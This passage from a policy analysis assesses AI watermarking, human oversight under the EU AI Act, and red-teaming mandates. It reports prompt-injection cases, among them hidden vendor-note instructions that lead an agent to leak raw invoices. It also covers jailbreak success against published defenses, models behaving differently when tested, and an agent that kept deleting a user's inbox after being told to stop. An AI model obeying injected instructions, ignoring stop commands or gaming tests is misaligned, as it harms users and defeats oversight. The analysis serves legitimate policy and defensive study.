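4. Later, a detector with the same key repeats the divisions and counts how many words were favored when the model chose them. It doesn't need the model itself.

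A person who has never seen the key will use favored words about a quarter of the time by chance, so the expected count in a 200-word text is 50. The standard deviation, which is the usual spread around this number, is the square root of 200 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 6.12. If the detector finds 90 favored words, the z-score, or the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is (90 − 50) / 6.12 = 6.5. The chance of a human text scoring that high is around one in a billion.

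By the same arithmetic, watermarks are harder to detect in short and mixed texts. If 45 percent of the words are favored, as in the example, but the text has only 50 words, the z-score falls to about 3.3. If a person adds 200 words of their own to the 200 watermarked words, the detector should find about 140 favored words in 400, compared with 100 by chance, and the z-score is 4.6. The evidence weakens as the human share grows, even if nobody is trying to evade detection.

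Other methods leave the model's probabilities alone and change only where the random numbers come from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one of these, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A secret key and the last few words determine the numbers used to choose the next word. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows the digits can check afterward whether the players used them.

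Both methods can mark text only where the model could reasonably have written something else. Anthropic's example is a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only one word can follow "Principia". Factual passages therefore carry a weaker mark than essays, and computer code carries a weaker one still.

### What a detection proves

A detector can miss marked text or flag text that has no mark. Even a low rate of false alarms can make its results unreliable if few of the texts it checks come from an AI. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI-made texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If 1 percent of the texts it checks are AI-made, about half of the texts it flags will have been written by humans.

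| | 10% of texts are AI-made | 1% of texts are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Texts checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI-made texts flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Human texts flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 49% |

In the second case, a teacher who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse more students than she caught.

A watermark has an advantage here over software that detects AI text by its style, because its operator can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. If the operator of the word-counting detector requires a z-score of 4, fewer than one human text in 10,000 of this length should trigger it. At that rate, if 1 percent of the texts are AI-made and the detector catches only half of them, about 98 percent of flags would be correct. But a stricter threshold also misses more AI-made texts, especially short ones. A law that requires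 "reliable" detection without specifying which error matters more leaves this choice to the company.

A clean result is much weaker evidence than a flag. Suppose that 10 percent of texts are AI-made but only half of those carry a mark that the detector knows. After a clean result, the chance that a text is AI-made is still about 5 percent. The other half might come from another company's model, since a detector recognizes only marks made with its own key.

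A flag also doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a text may trigger detection even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated what a person wrote. Anthropic's article adds that light proofreading will often change too few words to register, but the watermark cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. Someone who asked Claude to improve the English in their own essay could therefore get the same result as someone who had Claude write it.

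### Marks in images, sound and files

A watermark in an image is a pattern of changes to the colors of many pixels, too small for people to notice. Engineers usually train two programs together, one to add the pattern and one to find it. The training includes altered copies so that the detector learns to find the pattern after the image has changed. Other methods build the pattern into the process that generates the image. Watermarks in sound and video work on similar principles. Images, sound and video have far more room for a mark than text does, because a single photograph, for example, contains millions of pixels.

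With signed metadata, the system attaches to each file it saves a record that AI made or altered the content. It calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the code and the record with the kind of digital signature that Utah's 1995 law recognized. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. False alarms are very rare because the check is cryptographic rather than statistical. But the record is separate from the content, so it can be lost in ordinary handling. The European code therefore requires both signed metadata and a watermark.

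### What happens to marks in use

Many companies had done little to mark AI-generated images before the law required it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image-generation systems and found that 38 percent had adequate machine-readable marking and 18 percent had visible deepfake labels.

Tests suggest that social media platforms are the weakest part of the labelling system. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying signed metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it. The same year Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30 percent. Both tests came before the European and Californian duties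 applied, so they show what voluntary promises achieved and provide a baseline for judging the laws. However, Article 50(2) doesn't require platforms to improve their labelling.

Watermarks do badly against people who want to remove them. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked several leading image watermarks without knowing how the detectors worked. After the attack, detectors caught at most 43 percent of the most resistant kind. The winners of a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS reported in 2025 that they had removed 95.7 percent of the watermarks with negligible damage to the images. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a range of audio watermarks and found none that withstood every distortion they tried.

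Skilled researchers did these studies, and most people who share a fake will not go to such trouble. But one skilled person can publish a tool that others use. The code's ban on offering tools for circumventing marks applies only to signatories.

Forgery may be more harmful than removal, because someone who can put a false AI mark on a genuine photograph can discredit real evidence of a crime. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that, for less than $50, they could imitate the text watermarks they attacked, with an average success rate above 80 percent. The European code makes companies assess copying attacks. Signed metadata offers better protection because a forger would need the signer's secret key. California's requirement that a mark be hard to remove does not address forgery.

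### Limits on better watermarks

Engineers will improve these results, but there are limits. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody can remove it without noticeably damaging the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can tell whether an altered version is still as good as the original and can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. The attacker needs neither the key nor knowledge of the method.

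Watermarks can still be useful despite the proof, because removing one may take more time or computing power than a casual user will spend, and the proof's assumptions may be false for some kinds of content. But as AI models get better at judging and altering content, both assumptions become easier to satisfy, which favors the attacker. California requires a disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, "to the extent technically feasible." Without that qualifier, the requirement may be impossible to meet.

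The software that runs a model adds the text watermarks described above as it chooses each word. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that doesn't add them. Researchers have tried training the watermark into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can also retrain them, which may remove it.

Lawmakers try to regulate open-weight models through the people who distribute or build on them. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains that open-source AI systems remain subject to Article 50, while the Commission's guidelines treat components such as models separately. A company that builds a public image generator on published weights therefore has to mark its output. The code encourages developers to watermark at the model level, but for open-source releases they need only tell users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.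 Starting in 2027, California's 2025 amendment forbids platforms that host generative systems from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required disclosures. That could keep unmarked systems off the best-known sites, but a forger could still run one on their own computer.

A careful forger can choose a model that doesn't add watermarks, so no watermark detector will find the fake. This weakness matters more to the purpose of the mandate than any laboratory score does. The marks will mostly appear on content from people who use ordinary commercial products and have no reason to hide that they used AI. If viewers come to expect a label on everything artificial, they may also trust an unlabelled fake more than they would have before the law.

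### How Anthropic complies, and the dispute over quality

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes its compliance in detail in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It commits to marking the output of models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 from the day of launch. Text gets a watermark, and supported image files get signed C2PA metadata. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that this covers no audio or video, because Claude does not natively generate either.

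Anthropic applies the marks worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit them to Europe. A European rule thus determines how Claude writes for users in countries whose legislatures have never considered watermarking. The Commission's guidelines exempt translations, but Anthropic marks them too because Claude chooses every word.

In August 2026 Anthropic was still working on watermarks for its older models, which had to comply by 2 December, and on a way for outsiders to check text for the mark. People can't learn anything from a watermark until they can use a detector.

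Users objected that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Anthropic answers that its watermark has no practical effect on quality and reports seeing none in internal tests, but gives no figures. It also cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users answers watermarked with SynthID-Text and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate controlled comparison, human raters saw no difference in quality either.

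The objection that watermarks lower the quality of text is sound for methods that raise the probability of favored words, since a stronger push makes the mark easier to detect and the text less natural. The objection is much weaker for methods that change only the source of randomness. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a watermark can be undetectable to anyone without the key, so a reader without it could not notice a loss of quality. Practical systems may not meet that ideal, and user ratings may miss small effects on specialized work such as poetry or legal drafting. The evidence makes a serious loss of quality unlikely, but it comes from companies that sell the models, and an independent test on Claude would be more convincing than an experiment on Gemini.

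### Grades by medium

The five questions give different answers for different media.

| Question | Text | Images | Audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work in controlled tests? | Yes for long prose; poorly for short or factual text and code | Yes | Largely, though not after every kind of distortion |
| Does it work in the field? | Good evidence on user ratings, little on detection | Platforms often fail to show the mark | Only one of eight platforms disclosed a test video |
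| Does it withstand an opponent? | No | No | No for audio; little evidence for video |
| Does it carry over to new systems? | Not to open-weight models that people run themselves | Same | Same |
| Can an inspector verify it? | Only with the developer's detector, and without an agreed pass mark | Signed metadata yes; watermark as for text | As for images |
| Grade for informing honest users | Partly proven for long text, unproven for short text | Partly proven | Partly proven |
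| Grade against a determined forger | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |

No medium earns the top grade, even for honest users. The tests measure whether software finds a mark or a platform displays it, not whether fewer people are deceived, which is the result the legislature wants. Signed metadata comes closest to the top grade because anyone can verify it and errors are rare, but it works only if platforms keep the record and show it.

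One good reason for naming a technique still applies to marking, because marking works much better if everyone uses the same method. This supports a common standard for signed records and a common way to query detectors. The case for a particular watermark is weaker, because developers can keep different watermarks as long as one query reaches all the detectors. A legislature that wants results should therefore put duties on platforms as well as developers, as China has done.

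The law should also require companies to publish how often their detectors miss marks and raise false alarms, for texts of stated lengths and after ordinary processing. Without those figures, a court, school or employer cannot judge how reliable a flag is. The legislature could reasonably leave text out of the requirement, as California did, until such figures exist. If the law does cover text, it should at least forbid punishing anyone based on a flag alone.

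## Judging a human-oversight requirement

From December 2027, a bank in the European Union that uses AI to decide who gets a loan will have to assign people to oversee the system. Applicants benefit only if those people notice the system's wrong decisions and leave its right ones alone. Many oversight laws assume that people can do this, and many experiments now test that assumption.

### What Article 14 requires

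Under the current text of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, oversight of high-risk systems must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in proportion to those risks and to the system's autonomy. The system must enable its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies.
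2. Remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Only the last item comes close to naming a device, and it accepts alternatives. The others describe what a person should be able to do or know, which is harder to inspect. The second is especially weak because, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, overseers need only "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Awareness may not help much. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites research finding that automation bias persists even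 after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's work.

The rule that two people must separately confirm a remote biometric match is more precise. If each independently rejects 40 percent of false matches, together they reject 64 percent. They will reject fewer if they trust the same machine for the same reasons. The possible exemptions for police and border uses could also remove the check where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

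### Who must act, and from when

The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must build in the oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, such as the bank. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think following the instructions may create a risk. Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch.

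These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The European standard on oversight is still a draft. Public comment on it closed on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards institute, DIN. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has meanwhile issued its own guideline on Article 14.

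Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, imposes an older and looser duty. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and policy documents from around the world and found that 20 restrict solely automated decisions in this way. Another 14 stress human discretion, including a Canadian directive that required a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, as a Washington State law did for government use of facial recognition, but none defines it precisely.

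### How an overseer can add errors

Suppose the bank's system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. The overseer catches 40 percent of the wrong ones, which corrects 8 and leaves 12. The overseer also overrides 5 percent of the 980 right decisions, which creates 49 new errors. The total number of errors rises from 20 to 61.

Even a careful overseer can add more errors than they correct. When right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, a small false-override rate can outweigh a much larger detection rate. Oversight reduces errors only if the detection rate times the number of wrong decisions exceeds the false-override rate times the number of right ones.

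| Share of the 20 wrong decisions caught | Errors corrected | False-override rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 40% | 8 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 12 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 20 | 2.0% |

By this count, even an overseer who catches every mistake does harm if they also override more than about 2 percent of the correct decisions.

The same overseer would reduce errors if the system got more than one decision in nine wrong. If it got 200 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, for example, the overseer would correct 80 and spoil 40, leaving 160 errors. But a bank with such a system should probably fix it or stop using it, and Green gives the same advice about government algorithms that need frequent overrides.

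Some errors may also do more harm than others. Correcting 8 decisions while introducing 49 new errors is worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about six times as much harm as each new one. A legislator who expects oversight to reduce harm therefore needs estimates of the two rates, how often the system is wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What experiments on people and AI found

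Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.23).

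The figure that matters depends on what would happen without the mandate. If an official would otherwise decide alone, AI advice helps on average. But an oversight mandate usually adds a person to a system that would otherwise run by itself, so the comparison with the system alone is more relevant. Adding a person gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (−0.54), but the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46).

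In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, and people using the AI 69 percent. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and people using the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

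The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among set options (−0.27) and a small gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero). High-risk systems in hiring, credit and policing mostly support choices among set options. However, results varied widely around these pooled averages, and the experiments mainly tested people who received advice and then decided, not people monitoring a system that acts by itself.

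*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, updates that work with almost entirely new studies, on generative AI. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also tested AI alone, they trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory, but it is a reason not to require a person to review every output.

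Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence on them conflicts. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias. A law that required explanations as the means of oversight would be premature.

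Experiments with planted errors show automation bias most clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. So the 40 percent detection rate in the bank example is not pessimistic, even for experts.

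Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Evidence from actual government use is mostly discouraging as well. Green reports that police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of an algorithm's errors, so oversight can work, but legislators cannot assume that it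 will.

### Approving the actions of agents

An AI agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and the usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve the important ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

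Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 960 such requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. The rate was 24.2 percent among people who were shown the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence on its combined effect with earlier steps, but they also refused more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more information, since an ordinary log with the same facts did nearly as well and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

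Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower for participants who wrote standing rules beforehand. These participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Participants reported a high sense of control under every design, so asking users how much control they feel would be a poor test of an oversight interface.

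The next table applies the rates from both experiments to the bank's proportions, 20 wrong in 1,000.

| Overseer | Wrong actions refused | Right actions refused | Wrong actions that still pass | Right actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank example | 40% | 5% | 12 | 49 |
| Conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | 8.3% | 11 | 82 |
| Best interface (Hossain and colleagues) | 75.8% | 14.2% | 5 | 139 |
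| Approval of every action (Yan) | 59.6% | 5.9% | 8 | 58 |

Each overseer makes more mistakes than the agent would have made alone. But refusing a harmless action may delay the user by only a few seconds, while nobody can recall a leaked file. At the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, requiring approval is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than about nine times the harm of a needless refusal. That is plausible for payments, deletions and disclosures, and much less so for routine steps. The ratio is almost identical for the conventional prompt and the best interface, so the best interface stops more unsafe actions but is no more selective. Decisions also took twice as long with it, a median of 33 seconds against 16.

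Both experiments showed people far more bad actions than most users would see. People who see one bad request in fifty may well pay less attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review.

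Software may do part of this job better. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that traces which data went into each file and can block an action without consulting anyone. In their tests, it cut the rate at which one agent carried out unsafe actions from 43.3 to 5.0 percent and interfered slightly with harmless tasks. The designers tested their own tool on a small benchmark, so the evidence is limited. But a law that accepts only a person's approval would not count such a tool toward a company's compliance, even if it worked well.

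### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of oversight can reply that its purpose is accountability as well as accuracy. A person who understood a decision and could have changed it can answer for it, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this condition "tracing". Green objects that oversight often assigns responsibility to the wrong person. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief and the companies had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96 percent of the time. Naming an overseer therefore improves accountability only if the law also holds the organization responsible for choosing the system.

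People also want someone to appeal to. An official can hear that an applicant's income record is out of date or that the rule doesn't fit the case, and accuracy studies don't measure the value of such an appeal. This argument is sound, but it supports a right to human review after a decision more than a requirement that a person watch every decision as it happens. Green warns that such reviews can be slow and that many people lack the means or knowledge to request one, so the deployer would have to make requests easy.

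The third reason is emergencies. A person who stops a system once in ten years, when it begins refusing every applicant from one town, may prevent more harm than all the ordinary overrides cause. Average accuracy doesn't measure this benefit, or whether the person would notice the problem in time, which needs a separate test.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit that justification for public approval. He thinks even perfect oversight would not make an unjust system acceptable.

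### Testing overseers with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. An assessor could run such a test in the overseers' normal workplace.

The assessor would take past cases with known answers, change the system's output to a wrong one in some of them, and mix them all into the day's work without telling the overseers which they are. A second check would keep decisions on these cases from taking effect. From the log, the assessor would then calculate the share of planted errors that overseers caught and the share of correct outputs that they overrode. People working without the system should also decide the same cases, to show whether the system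 alone or a person alone would have done better than the two together.

The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the overseers' detection rate precisely. If overseers catch 20 out of 50, the true rate probably lies between about 26 and 54 percent, which is narrow enough to reject a claim of 80 percent. But if planted errors make up only 2 percent of cases, a test with 50 of them requires 2,500 decisions. Making errors more frequent shortens the test, but it may overstate how many errors overseers normally catch, because they will soon learn to expect mistakes.

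Workload needs its own test. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 decisions take more than nine hours, so a reviewer given four hours cannot look closely at each one. The assessor can repeat the test at several volumes and set the limit below the point where detection drops. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but does not test this.

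The relevant measure for a stop control is the time from a planted fault to a safe halt, compared with how fast the system does damage. If an agent deletes one message a second, and the user needs 30 seconds to notice and 10 more to find the control, the agent deletes 40 messages before the user can stop it. The control also has to work. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting, and continued when she told it to stop. An agent may not follow a plain-language instruction, but a control that cuts off its access does not depend on its cooperation. Stopping everything a developer runs is a separate problem that belongs under full shutdown.

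Langer and colleagues concede that such tests are expensive, need specialists and may not transfer from one workplace to another. They suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments where its results are unclear. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear but wrong result, so systems that affect people's liberty or livelihood should have the experiment even when the checklist result is clear.

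### Complying on paper

Langer and colleagues imagine a checklist whose items all come from Article 14. A company could truthfully tick that it made the overseer aware of overtrust, that the overseer received training and that there is a stop button, without showing that anyone ever caught an error. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies preparing for Article 26 point to an organizational chart as evidence of human oversight.

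A provider could meet much of Article 14 with a screen that displays a warning about automation bias, a confidence score and an "override" button. The deployer could then give each overseer ten seconds per case and require a written justification for every override but none for an approval. Approving would be easiest for the overseer, and the formal requirements would still be met. A law like Article 22 strengthens the incentive to do this, because even nominal human involvement may take a decision outside its scope.

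Counting overrides does not solve the problem. Some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people rarely disagree with the machine. A low override rate is a sensible warning sign, but setting a target rate would be harmful. If the bank's overseers had to override 100 of the 1,000 decisions and chose them at random, they would correct about 2 errors and create about 98 new ones.

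### Grades for single decisions and for agents

| Question | Single decisions, such as loans or diagnoses | Fast-acting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work in controlled tests? | Where people are better than the system; usually not where the system is better | Approval stops about half to three-quarters of bad actions and some harmless ones |
| Does it work in the field? | Mostly poor results from police and courts, with exceptions | Little evidence; users often switch approval off |
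| Does it withstand an opponent? | Not against an employer who wants a rubber stamp | Partly; hidden instructions got many unsafe requests past reviewers |
| Does it carry over to new systems? | Less well as systems overtake the people who check them | Poorly, because the usual methods assume a person who receives one output at a time |
| Can an inspector verify it? | Presence easily, effectiveness only with planted errors | Same, plus timed stops |
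| Grade | Partly proven where people do better than the system alone; otherwise unproven | Partly proven for approving a few costly actions; unproven for watching an agent live |

How well a human-oversight requirement works for single decisions depends on how the person compares with the system, which changes with each new version. A requirement that improves loan decisions this year may worsen them after an upgrade, so the deployer should have to repeat the comparison whenever the provider changes the model.

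For AI agents, the evidence favors requiring human approval only for actions the user can't reverse, such as payments, disclosures and permanent deletions. A law that required approval for every step would produce the constant prompts that lead people to switch approval off.

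## Judging a red-teaming requirement

A red team might try to get a chatbot to discuss nerve agents after it has refused, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows them. The team reports the attacks that work to the developer. A legislature that requires red-teaming gets a list of faults and may be tempted to treat a short list as proof of safety.

### Testing, publishing and letting outsiders in

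President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests. It did not make them publish anything or hire an outside tester. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, expressly including conducting and documenting adversarial testing (red-teaming). The article doesn't mention outside testers, but signatories to the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

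American states mostly regulate what a company must disclose. California's SB 53 requires a summary of each catastrophic risk assessment but lets the company choose the method. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach. Illinois's SB 315 adds third-party audits.

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require more outside checking than any of these, though it never names red-teaming. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk before release, including the results and how much outsiders took part. A large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue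 and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. That organization would report at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, estimates that about five companies are in this top tier.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, so a company that promised little can pass easily. The verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. The bill's standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and red-teaming cannot measure that balance.

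The verifiers would choose their own methods. Each applicant for a license must explain how it will keep its methods up to date, and the department must revoke the license if technology makes those methods obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, praises the bill for not writing one testing method into law. Letting verifiers choose avoids the mistake of the write-once rule for brokers' records, but it helps only if good methods exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal by the AI developer OpenAI for a similar federal regime and found that most of what the regime needs, including the measurement methods and the assessor institutions, had not been built. The FRONTIER Act gives the department 180 days to write licensing rules and very large developers a year after the first license to retain a verifier, so the first assessments might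 not happen until about eighteen months after the bill passes.

Congress is unlikely to pass the bill by early January, when it would lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Trahan published a summary of a redraft on 19 November but had not released the text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties, while the redraft would let stricter state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the redraft would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and that Obernolte has not signed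 on.

| Measure | Must the company test? | Must it publish an account? | Must an outsider assess? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No, but it had to report any red-team results to the government | No | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | No | No | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU code, safety chapter | Yes | A summary, where needed to deal with the risk | Yes, with exceptions | Voluntary, in use |
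| California, New York and Illinois laws | They must assess risk by a method of their choice | Yes | Only in Illinois | California's in force; New York's starts in January 2027; Illinois's enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | It must assess risk by a method of its choice | Yes, with redactions | Yes, for large and very large developers | In committee; redraft without text |

Some legislators want the government to do the testing. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes a bill that would have the Department of Energy offer standardized and classified tests of AI systems. Congress has not enacted that bill either.

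### What a clean result proves

One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, because the tester can show the developer the output, but a long run of unsuccessful attacks proves much less.

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the trials are independent and each has a 0.1 percent chance of failure, the probability of 3,000 refusals in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so the test puts a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 0.1 percent on the failure rate. If the model then receives 10 million such requests a day, the result is consistent with anything from zero to about 10,000 failures a day.

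As a shortcut, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Automated tools can send millions of requests, but the trials won't be independent, because testers usually write a few attacks and vary the wording. If the 3,000 requests came from 30 attacks with 100 versions each, and all versions of an attack succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only 30 independent trials. The upper bound would then be almost 10 percent.

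Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) shows this dependence. In a benchmark of prompt injections, which plant an attacker's instructions in material the model handles, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time, so presumably some targets gave way quickly and others resisted nearly every attempt. The single-attempt rate would mislead an inspector because real attackers seldom stop after one try.

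The 0.1 percent bound applies only to requests like those in the test, but attackers look for different ones and can publish whatever works. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What testers found, and what limited them

The result of red-teaming depends heavily on who does the testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. A company could have met a red-teaming mandate with the designers' tests, and an inspector who read only the report would have seen an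 excellent score.

The number of attempts matters as well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, which a small team could make in an afternoon.

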